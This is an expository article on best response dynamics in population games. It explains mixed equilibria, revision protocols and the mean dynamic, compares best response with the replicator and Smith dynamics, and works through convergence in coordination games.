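# Best response dynamics in population games: how players who switch to the current best reply reach pure or mixed equilibria

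## Populations, best replies and mixed equilibria

The best response dynamic models how behaviour changes in a large population whose members repeatedly play the same game. Each member uses one of a few strategies and occasionally gets a chance to switch to whichever does best against the others' current behaviour. *Social Stability and Equilibrium* (Gilboa and Matsui, 1991) introduced the model, and Matsui returned to it in a 1992 paper. Game theorists use it to study whether people who respond only to current conditions reach an equilibrium, and which one they reach. Depending on the game, the population may settle on a single strategy, settle into a mix of strategies, or cycle.

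The model belongs to evolutionary game theory, which began in biology. John Maynard Smith used games to explain why animals often settle conflicts by ritual display. In such models, behaviour changes through births and deaths. Economists adopted the approach once biologists had established it, and soon applied it to populations of people who make decisions (Sandholm, 2007, *Evolutionary Game Theory*).

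### Population games

A commuter choosing a route to work cares how crowded each road is but not who is on it, and one car more or less hardly changes anyone's journey. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, opens with this example, which has the main features of a population game: many players, each small and anonymous, whose payoffs depend on their own strategy and on how the others are distributed over the strategies. Sandholm (2009), in *Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics*, adds that there are finitely many populations, and that the members of a population choose from the same strategies and have the same payoff function. Payoffs must also vary continuously with the distribution of behaviour, so that they don't jump when behaviour shifts very slightly.

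In the model, the players form a continuum with total mass 1, so a single player has no weight. Real populations are finite, but Sandholm argues that the idealisation suits situations where one person's choice barely affects anyone else, or where people ignore such effects when they decide.

A population state lists the share of the population playing each strategy. With n strategies, it is x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where no share is negative and the shares add up to 1. In a pure state, everyone plays the same strategy, and eᵢ is the pure state in which everyone plays strategy i. When there are only two strategies, U and D, the share d playing D is enough to describe the state, since the remaining 1 − d play U.

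The game is a function F that assigns a payoff to every strategy at every population state. Fᵢ(x) is what a player of strategy i earns when the population state is x. A strategy that nobody uses also has a payoff, which is what the first player to try it would earn.

Some situations need more than one population. *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) gives the general definition, in which each population has its own mass, strategies and payoff functions. Gilboa and Matsui contrast encounters between a man and a woman, who come from separate groups, with encounters between two people of the same type. The single-population case is simpler, and the main questions about mixed equilibria already arise there.

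### Payoffs from random matching

Population games are usually built from a two-player game. Both players choose from the same set of strategies, and a player's payoff depends only on the two strategies chosen, not on which player they are. The entry Aᵢⱼ in row i and column j of the payoff matrix A is what a player earns by choosing i when the opponent chooses j.

Now let the members of a large population meet in random pairs to play this game. Someone who plays i meets an opponent playing j with probability xⱼ, since that is the share of people playing j. The expected payoff to i is therefore

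Fᵢ(x) = Aᵢ₁x₁ + Aᵢ₂x₂ + … + Aᵢₙxₙ,

or, for all strategies at once, F(x) = Ax. The same formula gives the average payoff when every player meets every possible opponent once, with no chance involved. Under random pairing, the entries of A have to be utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, meaning numbers whose averages correctly rank a player's preferences among gambles.

Payoffs of this kind are linear in the population shares, but not all population games have linear payoffs. The delay on a road stays nearly constant until the road fills up and then climbs steeply, so a realistic traffic game does not have the form Ax. Sandholm considers the linear case needlessly narrow for modeling large populations for their own sake. It dominates the literature partly because it is easy to handle, and partly because some authors use populations only to choose among the equilibria of a two-player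 game.

### Best replies and Nash equilibrium

A strategy is a best reply to the population state x if no other strategy has a higher payoff at x. Several strategies can tie for best. *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) writes br(x) for the set of best replies to x, and BR(x) for the set of population states in which everyone plays a strategy in br(x). If D is the only best reply, BR(x) contains only the pure state in which everyone plays D. If U and D tie for best, BR(x) contains every division of the population between them.

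A Nash equilibrium is a population state at which nobody could earn more by switching alone. In symbols, x ∈ BR(x). Written out, the condition is

if xᵢ > 0, then Fᵢ(x) ≥ Fⱼ(x) for every strategy j.

In equilibrium, all the strategies in use earn the same payoff, and no unused strategy would earn more. A pure state eᵢ is an equilibrium when i is a best reply to everyone playing i. It is a strict equilibrium when every other strategy would earn less.

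Every population game has at least one Nash equilibrium. The general proof uses Kakutani's fixed point theorem, which shows that an equilibrium exists but not how people would find it. Sandholm considers simply assuming that people play an equilibrium least convincing in the games where proving existence requires the full strength of such a theorem. The assumption is demanding in any large population, because it requires everyone to understand the game fully and predict correctly what everyone else will do.

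For random matching in one population, the Nash equilibria of F(x) = Ax are the symmetric equilibria of the two-player game, in which both players use the same pure or mixed strategy. Asymmetric equilibria of the two-player game do not correspond to any population state. For example, when two animals contest a piece of food, the two-player game has an equilibrium in which one escalates and the other backs down, but a single population has no separate roles to determine which animal escalates.

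### A mixed equilibrium as a split of people

A mixed equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which more than one strategy is in use. In a game between two individuals, it is usually interpreted as each player deliberately randomising with particular odds. In a population, nobody has to randomise. If one third of the people always play D and the rest always play U, anyone who meets a random member of the population faces D with probability one third, just as they would against a single opponent who randomised with those odds.

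This reading is as old as Nash equilibrium. John Nash described it in his 1950 doctoral thesis as the "mass-action" interpretation, but he never published that part, and few people knew of it for decades. The economist Jörgen Weibull quotes the passage at length in his contribution to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a Nobel seminar. Nash's participants need not understand the game or reason about it, and only gather experience of how well each strategy does. Nash supposes that each strategy is used with a stable average frequency. Participants learn what each strategy earns against those frequencies and then use only the best ones. So only best replies have positive frequency, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

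The argument is sound, but Nash assumes from the start that the frequencies are stable. He therefore shows that behaviour is at an equilibrium if it has settled down and people know what each strategy earns, but not that it will settle down. Weibull took Nash's remarks as a suggestion to look for equilibria among the stationary or stable states of an explicit adjustment process.

In biology, Maynard Smith's best-known stability concept is the evolutionarily stable strategy. A mixed strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few mutants cannot invade a population whose members all play it. Sandholm contrasts this with population games, where different members play different pure strategies. The average payoffs can be identical in both cases, but in a population game the share playing D changes only when individual members switch strategies.

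### Three games

Sandholm's 2009 chapter on the best response dynamic includes three small matching games whose equilibria take only a few lines to find.

**Coordination.** The strategies are U and D, and the payoff matrix is diag(1, 2), with 1 and 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Two players who both choose U earn 1 each, two who both choose D earn 2 each, and players who choose differently earn nothing. At state d the payoffs are

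F_U = 1 − d and F_D = 2d.

The two payoffs are equal when 1 − d = 2d, so the mixed equilibrium is d = 1/3, where both strategies earn 2/3. U is the only best reply when d < 1/3, and D is the only best reply when d > 1/3. Both pure states are therefore strict equilibria. For example, when everyone plays U, a U player earns 1 and a lone D player would earn 0.

The more rewarding strategy has the smaller share in the mixed equilibrium because the shares must make players indifferent between the two strategies. Matching on D is worth twice as much as matching on U, so the strategies are equally attractive only if D players are half as common as U players. For the payoff matrix diag(a, b) with positive a and b, the same calculation gives d = a/(a + b).

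The mixed equilibrium is also a poor outcome. Two random members of the population fail to match with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the payoff of 2/3 is lower than at either pure state. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) describes two-action coordination games in general as having two strict pure equilibria, in which people coordinate, and a mixed equilibrium, in which they often fail to.

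**Anti-coordination.** The matrix is diag(−1, −1). Players who choose the same strategy lose 1 each, and players who choose differently lose nothing. Now

F_U = −(1 − d) and F_D = −d,

and the two are equal at d = 1/2, where everyone earns −1/2 on average. Neither pure state is an equilibrium, since in a population where everyone plays U a lone player of D would earn 0 while the others earn −1. The half-and-half split is the only Nash equilibrium.

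Hawk-Dove is the better-known game of this type. Hawks escalate a contest, and Doves only display. In Sandholm's version, two Hawks get −1 each, two Doves get 1 each, and a Hawk who meets a Dove gets 2 while the Dove gets 0. Hawk's advantage over Dove is the share of Doves minus the share of Hawks, just as U's advantage over D in diag(−1, −1) is the share playing D minus the share playing U. Best replies depend only on these differences, so the two games have the same best replies at every state and the same equilibrium. In Maynard Smith's story, animals contest a resource of value v, an injury lowers an animal's payoff by c, and a fraction v/c of the population escalates at equilibrium. Sandholm's payoffs correspond to v = 2 and c = 4.

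**Rock-Paper-Scissors.** A win earns 1, a loss costs 1 and a tie is worth 0. Writing x_R, x_P and x_S for the shares,

F_R = x_S − x_P, F_P = x_R − x_S and F_S = x_P − x_R.

The only Nash equilibrium has one third of the population on each strategy. Whatever one player wins the other loses, so the average payoff in the population is always 0. At an equilibrium everyone earns the highest payoff available, so that payoff must be 0. The three payoffs also add up to 0 at every state, so if none of them exceeds 0, they must all equal 0, and then the three shares are equal. The equilibrium stays at one third each even if the gain from a win is larger or smaller than the loss from a defeat.

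### The problem of indifference

At a strict pure equilibrium, each player would lose by switching. When everyone plays D in the coordination game, for example, switching to U lowers a player's payoff by 2. At the mixed equilibrium d = 1/3, D and U both earn 2/3, so players have no incentive to keep their current strategies, even though the equilibrium requires exactly one third of the population to play D.

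Gilboa and Matsui build their paper on this difficulty. They write that even if all players are perfectly rational and the population is already at the mixed equilibrium, there is "no compelling reason to believe it would stay there". A mixed equilibrium typically leaves people with more than one best reply, so they can drift from one strategy to another without making a mistake, moving the population state off the equilibrium. Economists had long studied whether markets move towards equilibrium prices, and Gilboa and Matsui consider the corresponding question harder to avoid in games because of these multiple best replies.

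John Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 prize with Nash and Reinhard Selten, made a similar observation at the Nobel seminar. He noted that each player in a mixed equilibrium has infinitely many other best replies, which makes such equilibria "potentially unstable". He proposed letting payoffs fluctuate slightly at random. Almost every Nash equilibrium then corresponds to a strict equilibrium in pure strategies of a game with fluctuating payoffs. In a population, people could have small private leanings that happen to add up to the required split. This gives each person a reason for their choice at the equilibrium, but it does not explain how a population that starts elsewhere would get there. Harsanyi's argument also applies to the mixed equilibria of both the coordination and anti-coordination games, even though they respond to drift in opposite ways. If slightly too many people play D, D becomes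 strictly better in the coordination game, while U becomes strictly better in the anti-coordination game.

Because players are indifferent at the equilibrium, what happens next depends on the payoffs nearby and on the revision protocol, the rule for when players reconsider and what they switch to.

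## Setting up the revision rule and the equation of motion

Under the best response dynamic, each player reconsiders their strategy at random times, looks only at current payoffs, and switches to a best reply. These three parts of the rule are separate modelling choices, and together they determine how the population state moves.

### When players reconsider

People don't review all their choices continuously. A commuter may take the same road for months before checking whether another has become quicker. Sandholm calls this inertia and considers it natural when players take part in many games and give each limited attention.

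To model inertia, we assume that each player has a random alarm clock and can change strategy only when it rings. The clocks are independent, and the time between rings follows an exponential distribution with rate 1. The average wait is therefore one unit of time, which may be a day or a year depending on the application, and the chance of a ring in the next instant doesn't depend on when the last one occurred. About 37% of the players (a fraction e⁻¹) have had no chance to revise after one unit of time, and about 5% have had none after three. Doubling the ring rate takes the population along the same path in half the time.

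Inertia can affect the outcome as well as the speed. Suppose everyone in the anti-coordination game diag(−1, −1) plays U, and all players revise simultaneously. D is the best reply, so they all switch to D, and at the next revision they all switch back. With independent clocks, only a small share of the population switches in any short interval, so payoffs change gradually.

### What players look at

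Revising players are also myopic, meaning they respond to current payoffs and do not forecast how others will behave. Sandholm argues that inertia and myopia support each other, since a strategy that does well now will probably keep doing well if others adjust slowly. A large population also supports myopia, because nobody needs to consider how a particular opponent might later retaliate.

The assumption that players are myopic matters. In the coordination game diag(1, 2), when 30% of the population plays D, U earns 0.7 and D earns 0.6, so a myopic player chooses U. A patient player who expects everyone else to move to D as their clocks ring would do better to choose D, and if all players reason this way, their expectation comes true. In 1995 Akihiko Matsui and Kiminori Matsuyama published a model that keeps inertia but makes players forward-looking. Sandholm classes their "perfect foresight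 dynamics" as adjustment within an equilibrium, whereas the best response dynamic describes players who are still out of equilibrium.

### From individual switches to an equation

Take a population of N players and let ρᵢⱼ be the probability that a player of strategy i chooses strategy j when the clock rings. This includes ρᵢᵢ, the probability of staying with i. Sandholm derives the motion of the population state by counting the switches that occur in a very short time dt:

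- Nxᵢ players currently use strategy i, and their clocks ring about Nxᵢ dt times.
- A share ρᵢⱼ of those rings leads to strategy j, so about Nxᵢρᵢⱼ dt players move from i to j.
- The number of i players therefore rises by the sum of Nxⱼρⱼᵢ dt over all strategies j, and falls by the sum of Nxᵢρᵢⱼ dt.

Dividing by N and by dt gives the rate of change of xᵢ, written ẋᵢ:

ẋᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼρⱼᵢ − xᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ.

The first sum is the inflow into strategy i and the second term is the outflow. Sandholm calls this equation the mean dynamic because it gives the expected motion. In a finite population the actual motion also has a random part, which averages out as N grows. The equation also holds when the ρᵢⱼ are switching rates per unit of time, which need not add up to 1, so it can be used to compare very different revision protocols.

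### Inserting the best response protocol

Suppose that the current state has a single best reply, b. Every player whose clock rings then chooses b, whatever that player is using now, so ρᵢb = 1 for every i and all other probabilities are 0. The inflow into b is the sum of all the shares, which is 1. The outflow is x_b, since the formula counts b players who revise and stay as leaving and coming straight back. No other strategy has any inflow. The result is

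ẋ_b = 1 − x_b, and ẋᵢ = −xᵢ for every other strategy i.

In vector form this is ẋ = e_b − x, so the population state moves straight towards the pure state e_b. Its speed is proportional to the remaining distance, because fewer revising players switch as more of the population plays b.

In the coordination game diag(1, 2), D earns 0.8 and U earns 0.6 when d = 0.4, so D is the best reply and ḋ = 1 − d = 0.6. During the next 0.01 units of time, about 1% of the population revises. Of these players, 60% are using U and switch, while the other 40% already play D, so d rises from 0.4 to about 0.406. It would rise at the same speed if the payoff gap were larger or smaller, as long as D still earned more.

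When several strategies tie for best, the protocol does not determine which of them a revising player chooses. Different players can make different choices, so the revising players as a group may split over the tied strategies in any proportions. BR(x), the set of population states in which everyone plays a best reply to x, contains all these possibilities. The general form is therefore

ẋ ∈ BR(x) − x.

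Here BR(x) is the set of possible distributions of the revising players' new strategies, and −x accounts for the strategies they give up. The equation uses ∈ instead of an equals sign because the velocity can be any member of a set of allowed velocities. This kind of equation is called a differential inclusion.

In the coordination game the tie occurs at d = 1/3. If a share s of the revising players chooses D there, then ḋ = s − 1/3, and s can be anything from 0 to 1. The complete description is

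- ḋ = −d when d < 1/3,
- ḋ ∈ [−1/3, 2/3] when d = 1/3,
- ḋ = 1 − d when d > 1/3.

The velocity jumps from about −1/3 to about 2/3 as d passes the mixed equilibrium. Because of this jump, the standard theorem guaranteeing that a differential equation has exactly one solution from each starting point does not apply. Viossat (2012), in *Game dynamics and Nash equilibria*, therefore defines a solution as a continuous path that satisfies the inclusion at almost every moment. At least one such path starts from every population state, but there may be more than one.

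### The model from 1991 to 1995

In *Social Stability and Equilibrium*, Gilboa and Matsui compare the members of a large population to buyers and sellers in a competitive market, who ignore their own effect on prices. They start from four requirements rather than from alarm clocks. First, players must be small and anonymous, so that nobody has to think about retaliation. Second, behaviour must change continuously, since only a small proportion of people notice and respond to the current pattern within a short time. Third, those who respond choose best replies to current behaviour. Fourth, people cannot recognise that behaviour exactly, however much information they gather.

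The last requirement makes their equation slightly different from the modern one. They consider paths p(t) that satisfy

ṗ(t) = a(h(t) − p(t)),

where the constant a sets the speed and h(t) is a mix of best replies to population states within a small distance ε of p(t). One state is accessible from another if such paths lead to it, or arbitrarily close to it, as ε shrinks to zero. Gilboa and Matsui then define a cyclically stable set as a set of states that are all accessible from one another and from which no outside state is accessible. Once the population enters such a set, it may keep moving around inside but does not leave. If the set contains only one state, they call that state socially stable.

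They prove that every game has at least one cyclically stable set, that every socially stable state is a Nash equilibrium, and that every strict equilibrium is socially stable. A socially stable state need not be strict, however. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the mixed equilibrium is socially stable but not strict. The mixed equilibrium of a coordination game is not socially stable, so social stability distinguishes two mixed equilibria that look equally fragile if we consider only the players' indifference between strategies.

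Matsui's 1992 paper, *Best response dynamics and socially stable strategies*, covered the relation to the evolutionarily stable strategy. It also covered preplay communication, in which players exchange messages before they choose, and forward induction, in which a player infers an opponent's plans from that opponent's earlier moves.

Sandholm credits the mathematician Josef Hofbauer with writing the model as a differential inclusion in a 1995 paper. Setting a = 1 and ε = 0 in Gilboa and Matsui's equation gives Hofbauer's form, ẋ ∈ BR(x) − x. This version is simpler to work with, but it drops the fourth requirement because revising players respond to the exact population state.

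### The link with fictitious play

The same equation had an older source in fictitious play, a procedure George Brown proposed around 1950 for two individual players rather than a population. The players meet repeatedly, and in each round each chooses a best reply to the average of the opponent's past play.

Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat, in *Time average replicator and best reply dynamics*, show how close the two processes are when time is continuous. Let z_t stand for both players' current strategies and Z_t for the averages of their play up to time t. An average over a record of length t moves towards the newest entry at speed 1/t:

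Ż_t = (z_t − Z_t)/t.

Each player's current strategy is a best reply to the opponent's average, so z_t ∈ BR(Z_t), and

Ż_t ∈ (BR(Z_t) − Z_t)/t.

This is the best response dynamic with a separate population for each role, except for the factor 1/t. Measuring time by s = ln t removes that factor. One unit of s then passes each time the record becomes e ≈ 2.7 times as long.

Old rounds in the record thus have the same role as people who have not yet revised. The averages in fictitious play change more slowly over time, because each new round counts for less in a longer record, while a population revises at a constant rate. The paths are otherwise identical, so a proof that one process converges to equilibrium also applies to the other, but an estimate of how long convergence takes does not. Gilboa and Matsui say that their solution concept differs from fictitious play. This is consistent with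 the later result, since their concept is a set of states that allows for small errors in recognising current behaviour, and the equivalence concerns paths without such errors.

### Imitation and pairwise comparison

Critics often call evolutionary models arbitrary because the modeller can choose among many rules of behaviour once players need not be fully rational. Sandholm replies that one should trust conclusions that hold for whole families of similar rules. Comparing the best response protocol with two alternatives shows which of its properties depend on the particular rule.

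Under the first, a revising player looks at one randomly chosen member of the population and considers copying that person. The player switches only if the other strategy earns more, with a probability proportional to the difference. The switch rate is ρᵢⱼ = xⱼ[Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊, where [z]₊ equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The factor xⱼ is simply the chance of meeting a j player. Inserting this rate into the mean dynamic gives

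ẋᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼxᵢ[Fᵢ − Fⱼ]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ[Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊ = xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄),

where F̄ is the average payoff in the population. This is the replicator dynamic, the best-known equation in evolutionary game theory. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced it in 1978 as a model of biological reproduction, in which types with above-average payoffs leave more offspring. Imitation leads to the same equation without any births or deaths.

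The second alternative is pairwise comparison. A revising player picks a strategy at random from the list of all strategies, whether or not anyone is using it, and compares its payoff with that of the current strategy. The switch rate is ρᵢⱼ = [Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊, without the factor xⱼ, and the mean dynamic becomes

ẋᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼ[Fᵢ − Fⱼ]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ [Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊.

Michael Smith proposed this equation in 1984 to describe how drivers change routes in a road network, and game theorists call it the Smith dynamic.

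| | Best response | Replicator | Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs a revising player must know | Those of all strategies | Own payoff and that of one other person | Own payoff and that of one listed strategy |
| Can an unused strategy appear? | Yes, if it is a best reply | No | Yes, if it earns more than a strategy in use |
| Rest points | Exactly the Nash equilibria | All Nash equilibria, and every pure state | Exactly the Nash equilibria |
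| ḋ at d = 0.4 in the game diag(1, 2) | 0.6 | 0.048 | 0.12 |

The last row shows that the three rules move the population in the same direction but at very different speeds. With two strategies in use, there are only two possible directions, and all three rules favour the better strategy. If all payoffs were ten times larger, the replicator and Smith velocities would be too, but the best response velocity would stay at 0.6.

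A rest point is a state where the population can stay. For the best response dynamic, this requires 0 ∈ BR(x) − x, or equivalently x ∈ BR(x), which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Because the dynamic is a differential inclusion, other solution paths may still lead away from a rest point.

The rest points of the Smith dynamic are exactly the Nash equilibria. Players never leave a strategy that earns the highest payoff, so at a rest point nobody can be entering it either. Players of any worse strategy would switch to it at a positive rate, so no worse strategy is in use, and the state is a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, at a Nash equilibrium no player can find a better strategy, so the state does not move.

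The replicator dynamic has additional rest points because players can only copy strategies that others are using. If everyone in the anti-coordination game plays U, D is the better strategy, but there is no D player to copy, so the population stays at U. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, give results that limit the importance of such states. Any stable rest point of the replicator dynamic is a Nash equilibrium, and so is the limit of any path that starts with all strategies in use and converges. In the anti-coordination game, a few D players are enough to move the population away from U.

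Sandholm proves that if players mostly imitate but sometimes use pairwise comparison, the rest points of the combined dynamic are exactly the Nash equilibria. Non-Nash rest points therefore depend on players relying on imitation alone, which seems a strong assumption for people who can see all their options.

Best response and imitation are also closely related in the long run, although their equations look different. Under the replicator dynamic, the logarithm of xᵢ/xⱼ grows at the rate Fᵢ − Fⱼ. If all strategies start with equal shares, xᵢ at time t is therefore proportional to exp(tF̄ᵢ), where F̄ᵢ is the average payoff of strategy i up to then. When t is large, a strategy with even a slightly higher average payoff than the others is used by almost the whole population. With random matching, the average payoffs equal the payoffs at the average population state, so the current state is close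 to a best reply to the average of past states, much as in fictitious play. Hofbauer and colleagues use this to prove that the time average of a replicator path approximately follows the best response dynamic, after the same change of time scale, with an error that vanishes over time. The replicator path itself may behave differently. For example, it may circle forever around an equilibrium to which its time average converges.

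Sandholm considers the Smith dynamic a better foundation for Nash equilibrium than the best response dynamic, because players need less information and small changes in payoffs alter their behaviour only slightly. The best response dynamic remains the simplest model of people who optimise when they revise. A Smith player with three options, by contrast, may well move from the worst to the second best.

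### Letting badly paid players revise sooner

The best response dynamic is discontinuous partly because the rate at which players revise does not depend on how much they would gain by switching. Zusai (2013), in *Tempered Best Response Dynamics*, makes players more likely to revise the further their current payoff is below the best available. Revising players still always switch to a best reply. Zusai connects the rule with switching costs and status-quo bias, the tendency to keep an existing choice unless the alternative is clearly better.

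Let q(g) be the rate at which a player revises when the gap to the best payoff is g. In the coordination game diag(1, 2) the gap between the two strategies is |3d − 1|, and the tempered dynamic is

- ḋ = −d·q(1 − 3d) when d < 1/3,
- ḋ = (1 − d)·q(3d − 1) when d > 1/3.

A constant rate q = 1 gives the ordinary best response dynamic. If q falls continuously to zero as the gap closes, the velocity also falls continuously to zero as d approaches 1/3, and the jump disappears. With q(g) = g and two strategies, the tempered dynamic is the same as the Smith dynamic. With more strategies they differ, because tempered players switch only to best responses, not to other strategies that would improve their payoff.

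Zusai shows that the tempered dynamic, like the replicator dynamic, is payoff monotonic. In some situations, this makes its medium- and long-run outcomes closer to the predictions of equilibrium refinements (stricter versions of Nash equilibrium) than those of the ordinary best response dynamic. Because the revision rate varies continuously with the payoff gap, Zusai can also use the theory of piecewise differential equations to find conditions under which solutions are unique and stable.

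## Solving a coordination game: exponential approach to a pure state

In the coordination game diag(1, 2), the best response dynamic follows one equation when the share d of players using D is below the mixed equilibrium d = 1/3, and another when it is above. Both equations are easy to solve by hand, and the solutions give d at every later time.

### From the equation to the path

Below 1/3, U is the best reply and ḋ = −d. Dividing by d gives ḋ/d = −1. The left side is the rate of change of ln d, so ln d falls by 1 per unit of time, which means

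d(t) = d(0)e^(−t).

Above 1/3, D is the best reply and ḋ = 1 − d. Here it is easier to follow the share playing U, which is 1 − d. This share falls at a rate equal to its own size, just as d does in the lower region, so

1 − d(t) = (1 − d(0))e^(−t).

Each formula holds only while d stays on the side of 1/3 where it started. In this game it always does, because d falls if it starts below 1/3 and rises if it starts above. The formulas therefore cover all later times and all starting points except 1/3 itself, where players are indifferent, so the population can follow many paths.

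| Time t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share playing D, starting from 0.30 | 30% | 11.0% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Share playing D, starting from 0.40 | 40% | 77.9% | 91.9% | 97.0% | 98.9% | 99.6% |

Solving for t gives the time at which the population reaches a given state. From d = 0.30, the share playing D falls to 1% when 0.30e^(−t) = 0.01, so e^t = 30 and t = ln 30 ≈ 3.4. From d = 0.40, the share playing D rises to 99% when 0.60e^(−t) = 0.01, so t = ln 60 ≈ 4.1. In both cases the gap to the pure state halves every ln 2 ≈ 0.69 units of time.

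Payoffs affect these paths only through the threshold, which is 0.1 in diag(1, 9). A population starting at 0.40 follows the same path towards D in diag(1, 2) and diag(1, 9), even though D's payoff is much higher in the second. A population starting at 0.20 moves towards U in diag(1, 2) and towards D in diag(1, 9).

### Why the approach is exponential

The factor e^(−t) is the share of players whose alarm clock has not yet rung by time t. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people start with D. U is always the best reply, so everyone whose clock rings chooses U and never goes back. The people still playing D at time t are therefore the original D players whose clocks have not rung. Clocks ring equally often for players of both strategies, so about 110 of the 300 are left after one unit of time and about 15 after three.

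The same reasoning applies to the U players when play starts from 0.40. Most of the population switches early, but a few people happen to wait a long time for their first ring, and they make up the long tail.

This tail depends on the clocks ringing at random. If each person instead revised at regular intervals of one unit, with the dates spread evenly over the population, a share 1 − t would still be waiting at time t. Everyone would have revised by t = 1, so the population would reach the pure state at that time. The average interval between revisions is one unit in both cases, but random clocks take about four times as long to bring 99% of the population to D from 0.40.

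### Straight lines with any number of strategies

Suppose that strategy i is the only best reply, so that ẋ = eᵢ − x. The gap x − eᵢ then shrinks by the factor e^(−t), as it did with two strategies. Sandholm (2013), in *Technical supplement to “Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics”*, gives the solution as

x(t) = (1 − e^(−t))eᵢ + e^(−t)x(0).

The state is a weighted average of the starting state and the pure state eᵢ, where the weight on the starting state is the share of players who have not yet revised. The population therefore moves in a straight line from the starting state toward eᵢ, slowing as it approaches.

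In the three-strategy coordination game diag(1, 2, 3), initial shares of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 give payoffs of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. The third strategy is therefore the best reply, although the first is the most common. After 0.69 units of time, the shares are 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65. The first two shares have both halved, even though the first strategy initially earned more than the second, because revising players switch to the best reply regardless of how the other strategies rank.

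The formula applies until the best reply changes. In the game diag(1, 2, 3) it never changes, because the best strategy's payoff rises with its share while the other payoffs fall. In other games the path may consist of several straight pieces. The survey *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes how the state moves toward one pure state until the best reply suddenly changes, then toward another.

Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, discuss a game in which this happens. Ernan Haruvy and Dale Stahl had used it in experiments with human subjects. The rows of its payoff matrix are (60, 60, 30), (30, 70, 20) and (70, 25, 35). Suppose half the population plays the first strategy and the other half plays the second.

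- The payoffs are 60, 50 and 47.5, so revising players choose the first strategy, and the share playing the second falls as 0.5e^(−t).
- The third strategy does well against the first, so its payoff rises as the first spreads. It reaches 60 when the second strategy's share has fallen to 2/9, at t = ln(9/4) ≈ 0.81.
- From then on the third strategy is the best reply. The state turns and moves straight towards the pure state in which everyone plays it, and 99% of the population does so after another ln 100 ≈ 4.6 units of time.

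So a strategy that nobody used at the start takes over the population, and the initial best reply loses all its players. To follow such a path, we solve for the time of each change and use the state at that time as the new starting point.

Exponential convergence to pure equilibria extends beyond coordination games. *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games* (2017) proves it for almost every potential game (where a single function captures all players' incentives) and almost every starting state.

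### The replicator dynamic near the threshold

If players imitate instead of choosing best replies, the population follows the replicator dynamic. In diag(1, 2), D's payoff exceeds the population average by (1 − d)(3d − 1), so the equation is

ḋ = d(1 − d)(3d − 1).

The threshold is again 1/3. Golman and Page note that in every symmetric two-strategy game, the two dynamics lead to the same equilibrium from the same starting point and differ only in how long they take. With three strategies, they may lead to different equilibria.

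The two dynamics differ most in how long they take when the population starts near 1/3. The best response dynamic moves away from this point at a speed of about 1/3 per unit of time on the way down and 2/3 on the way up. Under the replicator dynamic, the payoff gap is close to zero there, so hardly anyone who meets a player of the other strategy switches. At a small distance δ from 1/3, the replicator velocity is approximately (1/3)(2/3)(3δ) = (2/3)δ. The distance therefore grows like e^(2t/3), and a population that starts ten times closer needs an extra (3/2)ln 10 ≈ 3.45 units of time to get equally far away.

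The exact travel time follows from integrating dt = dd/[d(1 − d)(3d − 1)]. Define

T(d) = (3/2)ln|3d − 1| − ln d − (1/2)ln(1 − d).

The time from d(0) to a later state d is T(d) − T(d(0)). In the table below, each starting point is a tenth as far from 1/3 as the one before.

| Starting share playing D | Time to 99%, best response | Time to 99%, replicator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.09 | 4.57 |
| 0.34 | 4.19 | 7.91 |
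| 0.334 | 4.20 | 11.35 |
| 0.3334 | 4.20 | 14.80 |

The best response times never exceed ln(200/3) ≈ 4.2, but the replicator times have no upper limit. Starting from 0.34, the replicator dynamic takes 3.3 of its 7.9 units of time to reach 0.40, whereas the best response dynamic takes 0.1.

Dynamics other than imitation can linger near 1/3 too. Sandholm's supplement includes a standard theorem about equations whose velocity changes gradually with the state. If the velocity changes by at most K per unit change in the state, two paths that start a distance δ apart are at most δe^(Kt) apart at time t. Since one of these paths can be the one that stays at 1/3, a path that starts δ away from it needs at least (1/K)ln(Δ/δ) units of time to get a distance Δ away. This time grows without limit as δ shrinks. The Smith dynamic, in which players compare their strategy with a randomly chosen alternative,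 must therefore linger as well. The theorem doesn't apply to the best response dynamic because its velocity jumps at 1/3.

Because replicator velocities scale with payoffs, imitation in diag(10, 20) would bring the population from 0.40 to 99% in 0.46 units of time, much faster than the best response dynamic. Imitation is therefore not slower in general. The difference that holds at any payoff scale is that imitation's travel time grows with the logarithm of the starting point's closeness to the threshold.

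Even in diag(1, 2), imitation is faster than best response at the end of a move to D. When nearly everyone plays D, the payoff gap is close to 2, so under imitation the share playing U falls roughly like e^(−2t). Raising the share of D from 90% to 99% takes 1.3 units of time under the replicator dynamic and 2.3 under the best response dynamic.

*Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (Hirota, 2026) derives upper bounds on such times for two interacting populations with any number of strategies. For suitable starting points, the bound is a logarithmic term divided by a guaranteed minimum payoff advantage, where the logarithmic term depends on the starting shares and the required accuracy. For the best response dynamic, the corresponding divisor is the revision rate, 1. Hirota's bounds are easy to compute but can be loose. If both populations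 start at 0.40 in diag(1, 2), the bound on the time to 99% is about 25, while the exact time is 4.6. The bound uses the initial advantage of 0.2 throughout, although the actual advantage grows to nearly 2.

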